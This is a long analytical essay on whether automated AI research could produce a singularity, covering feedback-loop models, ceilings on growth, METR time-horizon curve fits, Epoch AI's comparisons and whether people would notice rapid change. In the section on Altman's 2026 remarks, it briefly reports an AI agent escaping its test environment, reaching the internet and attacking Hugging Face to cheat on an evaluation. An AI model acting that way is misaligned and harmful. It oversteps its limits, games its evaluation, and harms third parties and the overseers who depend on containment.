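*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Growth accelerates if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop would be strong enough. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough.

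Adding feedback loops makes acceleration more likely, but some of the loops are slow. AI can change a program in seconds, while a new chip factory takes years to build. In a model that ignores this difference, the rate of progress can become infinite in less time than it takes to build the factory.

### Improvement comes in steps

Ord makes this objection precise by pointing out that the economists' equations treat improvement as continuous, while real feedback takes time. He compares it to the squeal when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI research, each step can take months or years.

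Suppose that ability starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², with time in years. The smooth curve reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose instead that each generation of AI takes one year to build and adds A² to the ability of the one before:

| Years elapsed | Ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 42 |
| 4 | 1,806 |
| 5 | about 3.3 million |
| 6 | about 11 trillion |

Ability has only doubled by the date when the smooth equation gives infinity. It then grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains finitely many steps and each step adds a finite amount.

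A singular date is still possible if the steps become shorter. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time, by analogy with the time between parents and children in a growing population. He proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Ability grows without limit as the number of generations increases.

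If the generations take infinite time in total, only finitely many can finish before any given date, so ability is still finite then. If ability has an upper limit, even infinitely many generations can't take it past that limit. If the total time is finite and ability has no upper limit, infinitely many generations finish by some date, and ability passes every finite level before that date.

The next table compares three patterns of generation time. In the first, every generation takes a year. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, and in the third it takes 1/2^n of a year.

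| Generations completed | Years taken: one year each | Years taken: 1/n | Years taken: 1/2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.4 | just under 1 |
| No end | infinite | infinite | 1 |

If each generation doubles ability, the first pattern gives ordinary exponential growth. The second gives double exponential growth, with a million doublings in less than 15 years, but ability remains finite at every date. Only the third pattern reaches infinite ability, after exactly one year. The model of accelerating machines that Chalmers reports follows the third pattern.

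Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord compares two extreme loops. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Ability becomes astronomically large within a few generations but stays finite at every date, because the generation times have no finite total. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to ability. This loop reaches infinite ability after about 100 years, because its generation times add up to that total while its small gains add up without limit.

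The doubling time can therefore be misleading. In the table of yearly steps, it shrinks towards zero even though the generation time stays the same. Anyone who saw only the doubling time might expect the process to reach a singularity on a particular date, which it can't.

Li and colleagues, who showed that a fixed delay prevents ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, also calculate that growth can still be fast. In the long run, the logarithm of ability is multiplied by λ/β during each delay. With their illustrative ratio of 1.386 and a delay of three months, the total number of times ability has doubled would grow nearly fourfold every year.

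### When generation time has a floor

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to design, and a better method for the main stage of training might take months. AI can rewrite a model's surrounding software in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a system better at research. The gains from rewriting it would soon run out if nothing else improved.

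If each generation multiplies ability by the same factor, and generation time falls until it reaches a floor, Ord expects four phases:

1. People do nearly all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its floor, and ability grows exponentially at a machine pace.
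4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose every generation of AI doubles ability. The first takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but none can take less than a month. Without this minimum, ability would become infinite 24 months after the start.

| Months elapsed | Doublings completed | Ability | Length of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
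| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 6 months |
| 18 | 2 | 4 | 3 months |
| 21 | 3 | 8 | 1.5 months |
| 22.5 | 4 | 16 | 1 month (the floor) |
| 23.5 | 5 | 32 | 1 month |
| 35.5 | 17 | about 131,000 | 1 month |

For nearly two years, an observer would see each generation take half as long as the one before, and could correctly calculate that ability would become infinite in month 24 if the trend continued. Ability in month 24 is actually only 32 times its starting level. The growth rate stops rising at about that time, but by then it is twelve times its initial value, and ability grows about 4,000-fold in the following year.

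Ability no longer reaches infinity in this example, but there is still a real change in its growth rate. On a chart with a logarithmic axis for ability, a gently sloping straight line bends upward into a much steeper one. The bend stays at the same date no matter when the observer looks, unlike the apparent wall on an exponential curve. The pattern resembles Hanson's sequence of growth modes.

The singular date is close to the end of acceleration only if the minimum time per generation is short. If no generation could take less than six months, acceleration would end after the first year. Ability would then double twice a year, and nothing special would happen in month 24.

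### Ceilings on ability

Jones's equation has no plateau. Its diminishing returns can slow growth but never stop it, which Ord regards as a by-product of using powers of A. A more realistic equation could include a term that is tiny at first but eventually cancels the growth.

Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. A growing AI system could reach several other limits first, so its ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

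Chips are one of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is less than two doublings. If software doubled every month, as in the example with a floor, it would double twelve times in that year, so nearly all the growth would have to come from using existing chips better. Silicon chips also have a maximum efficiency, which may be far below what physics allows for other kinds of computer.

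Engineers can already calculate the limits of some software improvements. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. Improvements to one part of a system may also stop mattering before that part is perfect. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computing power. Even if AI improved one until it needed no computing power, the whole system would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates, then stalls until AI can improve the other parts.

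Training takes time because many of its calculations depend on earlier ones. Extra chips let researchers do more training runs at once, but each run must still do those calculations in order. Trammell writes that only better technology, such as faster chips, would shorten the time this takes.

Data could run short too. Ord notes that existing records contain little of what people know but never put into words. An AI system might then be extremely good at subjects with plentiful data and much weaker at others. But Ho and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that most algorithmic progress lets AI learn more from the same data.

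Energy and the speed of light set the outermost limits, and because of them even exponential growth in resources would have to end. Ord puts the number of stars in the galaxy at 200 billion, so going from the energy of one star to that of all of them would take about 38 doublings. At one doubling a month, that would take just over three years, but light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A civilization that spread outward at the speed of light would control a volume proportional to the cube of the time elapsed. Its growth rate would be 3 divided by that time, or 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years.

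### Does a ceiling tell us when growth will stop?

Physical limits rule out infinite growth, but they may be too far away to help with forecasts for the next few decades. Scott Alexander makes this argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, but objects to people who assume that this will happen just when they are making their forecast.

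Alexander gives examples of forecasters who made this mistake. Year after year, official projections showed the growth of solar power levelling off, but it kept growing. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening out in countries where they kept falling. The airspeed record, however, did level off, at about 3,500 km/h. He thinks an engineer who understood the engines, and an economist who understood the incentives to build better ones, could have predicted this.

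For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 it had lasted seven years. Under the rule, the chance that the trend ends within the next s years is

s/(7 + s)

This gives a 50% chance that it ends within seven years and a 22% chance that it ends within two.

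The result depends on the starting date. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Starting from 2010 instead of 2019 would raise the expected remaining time to 16 years and cut the chance of an end within two years to 11%. The forecast also depends on when someone makes it. With a 2019 start, an observer in 2026 expects the trend to last until 2033. If it does, an observer in 2033 will expect it to last until 2047. The predicted end moves two years later for every year that passes, twice as fast as Kelly's mirage.

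Lindy's law is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else about a trend, but it gives no reason to expect a date when progress becomes infinite. It estimates how long the trend will keep its present shape, and the trend could then either speed up or slow down. Knowledge of the process itself is a better guide where it exists. For example, a program already at 50% efficiency can double its speed at most once more, however long it has been getting faster.

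### A tenfold speed-up without a singularity

Progress could become extremely fast even if its growth rate rose only once. Ord considers what would happen if AI changed the level of technology at time t from A(t), the level human research alone would reach, to A(10t). Each year would then bring as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade.

Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, which compounds to about 10,000-fold over ten years. The tenfold speed-up would fit that growth into one year. Growth would still be exponential, but any threshold level that was thirty years away would be three years away. Benjamin Todd, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, thinks feedback loops could make society change 10 or even 100 times as fast.

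If everything sped up tenfold, progress would look unchanged when measured by a clock that also ran ten times as fast. Ord worries that some work might not speed up as much. AI companies might develop new abilities ten times as fast, while safety research and public debate continued at close to their old pace. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a lead equivalent to several years of progress at the earlier pace.

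A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over nearly all the work that slows research down, but it doesn't require λ to be greater than β or generation times to approach zero. If a tenth of the time in each research project goes to steps that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for people or for physical experiments, even infinitely fast AI could make the project only ten times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would require those steps to take no more than a hundredth of the original time.

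## Do measurements of AI progress show an approaching singular date?

The equations for AI that improves AI do not determine the date, because nobody has precisely measured the quantities in them. A more direct approach is to fit curves to AI's measured performance and see whether they converge on a date. The most widely used series is METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures the time horizon

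METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes:

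chance of success = 1/(1 + (L/H)^b)

L is the length of the task, H is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, that chance is 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, reports that it could complete tasks of up to 25 minutes with 80% reliability (tdo, 2025). Those two figures make b about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 a 93% chance of completing a six-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it, since models usually finish several times faster than people do. The people timed start without background knowledge of the project, so they take longer than someone who already works on it.

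Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

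METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the models were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

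The horizon's doubling time has shortened. METR (January 2026) estimated it at about 196 days over the whole record, which begins in 2019, and about 131 days for models released since 2023. These correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used an earlier set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A singular curve requires a shrinking doubling time, but a single change from one steady rate to a faster one would also shorten it.

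### The hyperbola that METR's data seemed to follow

After METR published its result for GPT-5, a writer on LessWrong fitted the time horizons with

H = C/(t* − t)^q

This has the same form as von Foerster's equation for population, with q setting how abruptly the curve rises. The writer got a different date for each value of q:

| q | Singular date | What METR's measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
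| 1 | 6 November 2025 | The best model that month had a horizon of about 5 hours |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | Two days later METR warned that it could not measure above 16 hours |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | Five days later METR reported continuing exponential growth |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | Date still ahead |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | Date still ahead |

The writer considered 3 the highest plausible value, so every date they took seriously has passed. The third date fell two days after the one on which von Foerster's equation predicted an infinite population. An infinite horizon would have meant only that AI could reliably complete this kind of task at any length, and METR's old tasks could not have distinguished that from a horizon of a few days. The November results include longer tasks, so they give a better reason to reject the first three dates than the May results do.

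The dates contain little information beyond the growth rate in 2025, because the writer chose q and only the doubling time came from the data. On this curve the growth rate is q divided by the time left, so the time left is q times the doubling time, divided by 0.69. All five dates fall within about two weeks of the result of starting at one point in April 2025 and adding 196 days for each unit of q. Those 196 days correspond to a doubling time of 136 days, almost exactly Greenblatt's figure for 2025.

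The fit also kept improving as q rose, up to about 40. At the same spacing, q = 40 would put the singular date in the 2040s. As q increases, this kind of hyperbola becomes harder to distinguish from an exponential, so the better fit at high q suggested that the data were nearly exponential.

A critic on LessWrong found an error in the comparison. The original writer had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in hours. Fitting logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, so it allows large errors in hours for the latest models, whose horizons are longest. With q = 2, these fits had a total squared error of 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. When the critic fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also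 fit better when both curves were fitted to logarithms, and the original writer accepted the correction.

METR had reached the same result with earlier data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) compared a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. But the LessWrong critic advised against extending any of these curves far. A double exponential, which implies much faster growth later, looked almost identical to the exponential over the same data, and an S-shaped curve, which implies that growth will stop, fitted at least as well.

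### AI 2027 and doublings that keep getting shorter

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. This is plausible if going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks.

If each doubling is shorter than the one before by the same percentage, growth has a singular date. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of four months divided by 0.1, or 40 months. If each doubling is 15% shorter, the total is about 27 months. Both growth curves are hyperbolas too, with q about 6.6 in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

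In the thread that tdo started, one critic noted that the scenario projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Another pointed out that GPT-5 scored about 75% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, when the scenario had expected 85% that month. The scenario did overestimate the horizon. At the end of the year, the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, and GPT-5's 50% horizon had been more than five times its 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon was still far below four hours.

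In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questions what the horizon measures by comparing such forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI for research. He could not use METR's measurements for the newest models, so he estimated their horizons from other test scores. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times the horizon in internal work at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. The *AI 2027* line was more than 110 times too high for both. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

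Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible, no system could reach 80% success at any task length. His comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which had not released similar data.

A constant 33-fold gap between tests and real work would leave a singular date unchanged, because dividing a curve by 33 doesn't move the point where it becomes infinite. It would, however, delay the date when AI reaches a given level of ability in real work by about 22 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings and METR's doubling time is 131 days. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied. If the gap keeps widening, tests overstate the growth rate in real work, and any date calculated from that rate will be too early.

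### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The most careful comparison of curves is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April by a research organization that tracks AI progress. It uses four measures:

- its own Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of problems;
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

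Epoch AI combined mathematics problems of different difficulty by estimating an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a sharpness a for each problem. A model's chance of solving a problem is then 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). This chance is 50% when the model's ability equals the problem's difficulty, and it rises more steeply with ability when a is larger.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is time:

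| Curve | Formula | Singular date? |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | two straight lines | No |
| Straight line with at most one bend | one or two joined lines | No |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c × ln t) | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | No |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | No |
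| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Yes, at t₀ |

Because the time horizon is expressed as a logarithm, a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon itself, and an exponential means double exponential growth. The hyperbola in the table is also much more explosive than the LessWrong one. The logarithm of the LessWrong curve is a constant minus q × ln(t* − t), and none of the eight formulas has this form.

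A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI tested the curves on results it had held back. For the time horizon, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured how well the curve predicted later ones. It then repeated this process, adding one model at a time. Its main test was the average error in predicting the next six months. It also removed individual results, or blocks of them, to see whether a different curve would perform best.

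Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. Across those three, a pair of straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Two lines imply a change from one steady rate to another, as in Hanson's history of the world economy, and give no singular date. But several curves that bend upwards predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape. Reasoning may also not be the only cause of the steeper line, because at about the same time developers began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

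The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's conditions, with only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, are unlike those that recent training has focused on. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

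### A date calculated from human attention

Cam Pedersen (2026) calculated a singular date, partly as a joke, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. He fitted hyperbolas to five series: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; the amount of AI text a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the share of code written by the assistant Copilot; and the number of AI research papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly.

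Pedersen tried many singular dates for each series and looked for one that fitted better than the dates on either side. Four series had no such date, because the fit kept improving as the date moved later and the hyperbola came closer to a straight line. Only the count of papers had a best date, a Tuesday in 2034, and Pedersen added a countdown to it, precise to the millisecond. Correcting errors that a reader found in three MMLU scores did not change the date, because MMLU had no influence on it.

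Pedersen concludes that the quantity approaching infinity is "human attention, not machine capability". It is fair to treat a count of papers as a measure of attention, because it rises when researchers become interested in a subject, whether or not the machines are improving faster. But the conclusion about machine capability does not follow. An MMLU score cannot exceed 100%, so it could never show a singularity. The Copilot series had only two points, which any of the hyperbolas could fit perfectly. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, so a straight line means exponential growth.

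Even the number of papers may not be growing hyperbolically. Pedersen compared hyperbolas with one another and with a straight line, but not with an exponential. Some hyperbola will fit any upward-curving series better than a straight line does. If the number of papers doubled every year, a hyperbola fitted to a short record would put the singular date about three years after the middle of the record. As the record grew longer, that date would move later, much as in Kelly's argument.

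### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that progress is speeding up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

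Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

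METR did not calculate a singular date, and its figures would not fix one. On any hyperbola, the growth rate varies inversely with the time left, so comparing the growth rates in two periods gives the date, whatever the value of q. If a steady rise in the index represents exponential growth in ability, the estimates imply these dates:

| Estimate of the speed-up | Speed-up | Singular date, if growth is hyperbolic |
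|---|---|---|
| Lowest result for Anthropic | 1.1 | about 2039 |
| All developers | 1.4 | about 2029 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | autumn 2027 |
| Highest result for Anthropic | 2.9 | early 2027 |

If the growth rate has risen once and will now stay constant, there is no singular date. METR's data cover one change of pace, which fits both explanations.

The assessment still changed some forecasts considerably. The AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, calculated that AI was now speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given this a chance of under 4%. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated how fast time horizons would grow in 2025 and underestimated AI's contribution to research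 in 2026.

All the forecasters in the group now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This threshold is a level of ability, and reaching it does not depend on progress following a singular curve. One of their methods holds progress constant at its recent rate and still reaches the threshold by the end of 2027.

### How long a record would settle the question?

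An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor does not change the singular date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examined the human task times behind METR's chart. Systematic errors in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

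The scale itself is a harder problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of a bend in the curve can therefore come from the tasks, but this does not explain the faster growth since the spring of 2025, because OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of an hour and a half by then.

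The latest results are also too noisy to show which curve fits best. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, an exponential with a doubling time of 131 days predicts growth of about 1.5 times, while the LessWrong hyperbolas predict 2.0 times for q = 3 and 3.3 times for q = 2. The measured growth was about 2.4 times, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone is consistent with growth of 1.1 to 13 times.

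More years of data would help, because the curves eventually move far apart. The table compares steady four-month doublings with doublings that start at four months and get 10% shorter each time:

| Months elapsed | Growth with steady doublings | Growth with shrinking doublings | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times | 10 times | 1.3 |
| 24 | 64 times | about 415 times | 6.5 |
| 36 | 512 times | about 3.8 million times | about 7,400 |
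| 40 | 1,024 times | infinite | infinite |

The interval for Opus 4.6 covers a twelvefold range, so a single measurement that uncertain could not reliably separate the two curves even after two years. After three years the difference would be obvious if METR had tasks long enough to measure it, but the singular date would then be only four months away.

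## Would people living through it notice, and could they keep up?

METR's records cannot yet show whether AI progress is heading for a singular date, and Kelly thinks people could not tell from everyday experience either. In his 2006 essay on The Technium, he gives four objections to the singularity. The one he calls most important is that a great transition is "completely imperceptible" to the people inside it, who recognize it only after they have arrived.

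### The campfire story

Kelly illustrates this with a friend's story about cavemen sitting around a fire 100,000 years ago. One of them suddenly realizes they are talking, using words. The others don't understand him, and one asks whether he has finished with his bone, and then whether he has been drinking again.

Kelly considers language and writing singularities "of sorts", although the people who acquired them noticed no break. He also compares people to neurons. A single neuron could not imagine a mind, and the growth from a few cells to an alert brain would seem to it like a slow, smooth gathering of more neurons. The technology investor Esther Dyson suggested waking up as another example, because a dreamer does not know that waking is possible but understands it afterwards. Kelly therefore expects life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary. He expects things to speed up, but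 thinks the speed will hide the real change, "a change in the rules of the game".

The story helps Kelly less than he intends, because one of the cavemen does notice but can't convince the others. Language probably also developed over so many generations that no one could remember a time before it. That would explain why nobody noticed, without any general rule that lower levels cannot perceive higher ones. If a transition takes ten years, most adults will remember life before and after it.

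Kelly's claim is also hard to test. If people report nothing unusual, that fits his view and the view that nothing unusual is happening equally well.

### "Impressive but manageable"

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman instead expects people to notice each advance and then get used to it. In his example, people who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes", he writes, meaning the minimum that everyone expects. He thinks living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". As evidence, he asks readers to compare how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years were actually like.

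In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes nearly every step of this argument. He doubts that people are used to AI at all. Though he wrote about the newest models constantly, he had not found time to learn everything they could do. He thinks most people cope by picking up a few easy uses, taking those for granted and ignoring the rest. On this account, life in 2025 felt normal because few people were using what already existed. He adds that superintelligence would not make the world look strange until it had been built, however close people were to building it.

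Altman also writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people did all of this in 1000 BCE, so it is a very low standard for calling a world "not wildly different".

Mowshowitz objects most to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything, which Altman supports by pointing to the new jobs that followed the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz answers that nobody adapts to decapitation, and that adapting won't let people compete with something far more capable. His example is chess, where humans beat computers until computers began to beat humans. For a short time a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but after that the human added nothing. If other work follows the same course, he sees nothing left for people to manage.

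*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes *The Gentle Singularity* as an attempt to calm fears about jobs by making radical change "feel digestible". The article is still sympathetic to the gentle view, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to spread from the laboratory to the market.

Altman and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do. Altman's five-year comparison is reasonable evidence about how the next five years will feel if AI remains a tool, but weak evidence if AI replaces the people who use it, because no such replacement happened between 2020 and 2025.

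### Has it already happened?

In July 2026 Altman went further and said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the debate that followed. A week earlier, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about this and other advances.

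Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He accepted that losing control of an AI would be part of a singularity, but said the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. This agent was still trying to complete a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

Quiroz-Gutierrez concludes from the episode that a singularity may be hard to recognize. If it is gradual, as Altman describes it, people could treat every new ability as another sign that it has arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's version, by contrast, as an unmistakable break, but Kurzweil himself told Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event.

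Some people think the exact moment will stay unknown even in hindsight. At the start of 2026, the novelist Robin Sloan announced in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, had arrived, but wrote that "we'll never know" exactly when. Kelly expects the transition to be clear from the new level, but Sloan believes he is already on that level and still can't say which model was the first AGI.

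### People underestimate exponential growth

Fast change might feel ordinary for at least two separate reasons, and researchers have evidence on both. One is that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. In experiments that the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975, people saw five numbers from a growing series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and had to continue it. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

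Wagenaar later summarized the results with a simple model. If the true growth factor at each step is e^b, people behave as if it were

α × e^(βb)

where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. In other words, they understand that the series multiplies, but they take in less than a fifth of the exponent. With β at 0.2, somebody who sees the series above multiplies by 1.22 at each step instead of 2.72, and after five steps expects about 400 instead of 22,000.

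Seeing more points on a curve does not necessarily help people extrapolate it. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, gave 128 psychology students the same curves with three, five or seven points marked. The students who saw three points gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, and therefore closer to the truth. They had not understood the growth any better, since β was close to zero in every group. The larger gaps between their numbers had only made them more willing to guess a high number. People who follow AI through a new model every few weeks may be like the students who saw seven points, since each step they see is small.

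People also judged falling exponential series better than rising ones in experiments by Timmers and Wagenaar. Their paper, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), compares a series that rises from 3 to 148 with one that falls from 22,026 to 403. If both continue for five more years, the first reaches 22,026 and the second reaches 3. Many readers find the first answer much harder to believe.

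This research should be read with some caution, because *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) found serious flaws in one of its most cited studies. But experiments done since that study, with different designs, have found the same bias. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three of them, run online in the United States in March 2020, while coronavirus cases were doubling every three days.

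In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they remembered the curve as nearly a straight line. This matters for the singularity because they misjudged growth that they had just lived through and that was in the news every day, rather than growth they were forecasting.

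In the third experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. People who had to work it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed in one go. Working step by step had not helped in the 1975 experiments, where people had to find the growth factor for themselves. In the coronavirus study they already had the doubling time, and each step was exactly one doubling.

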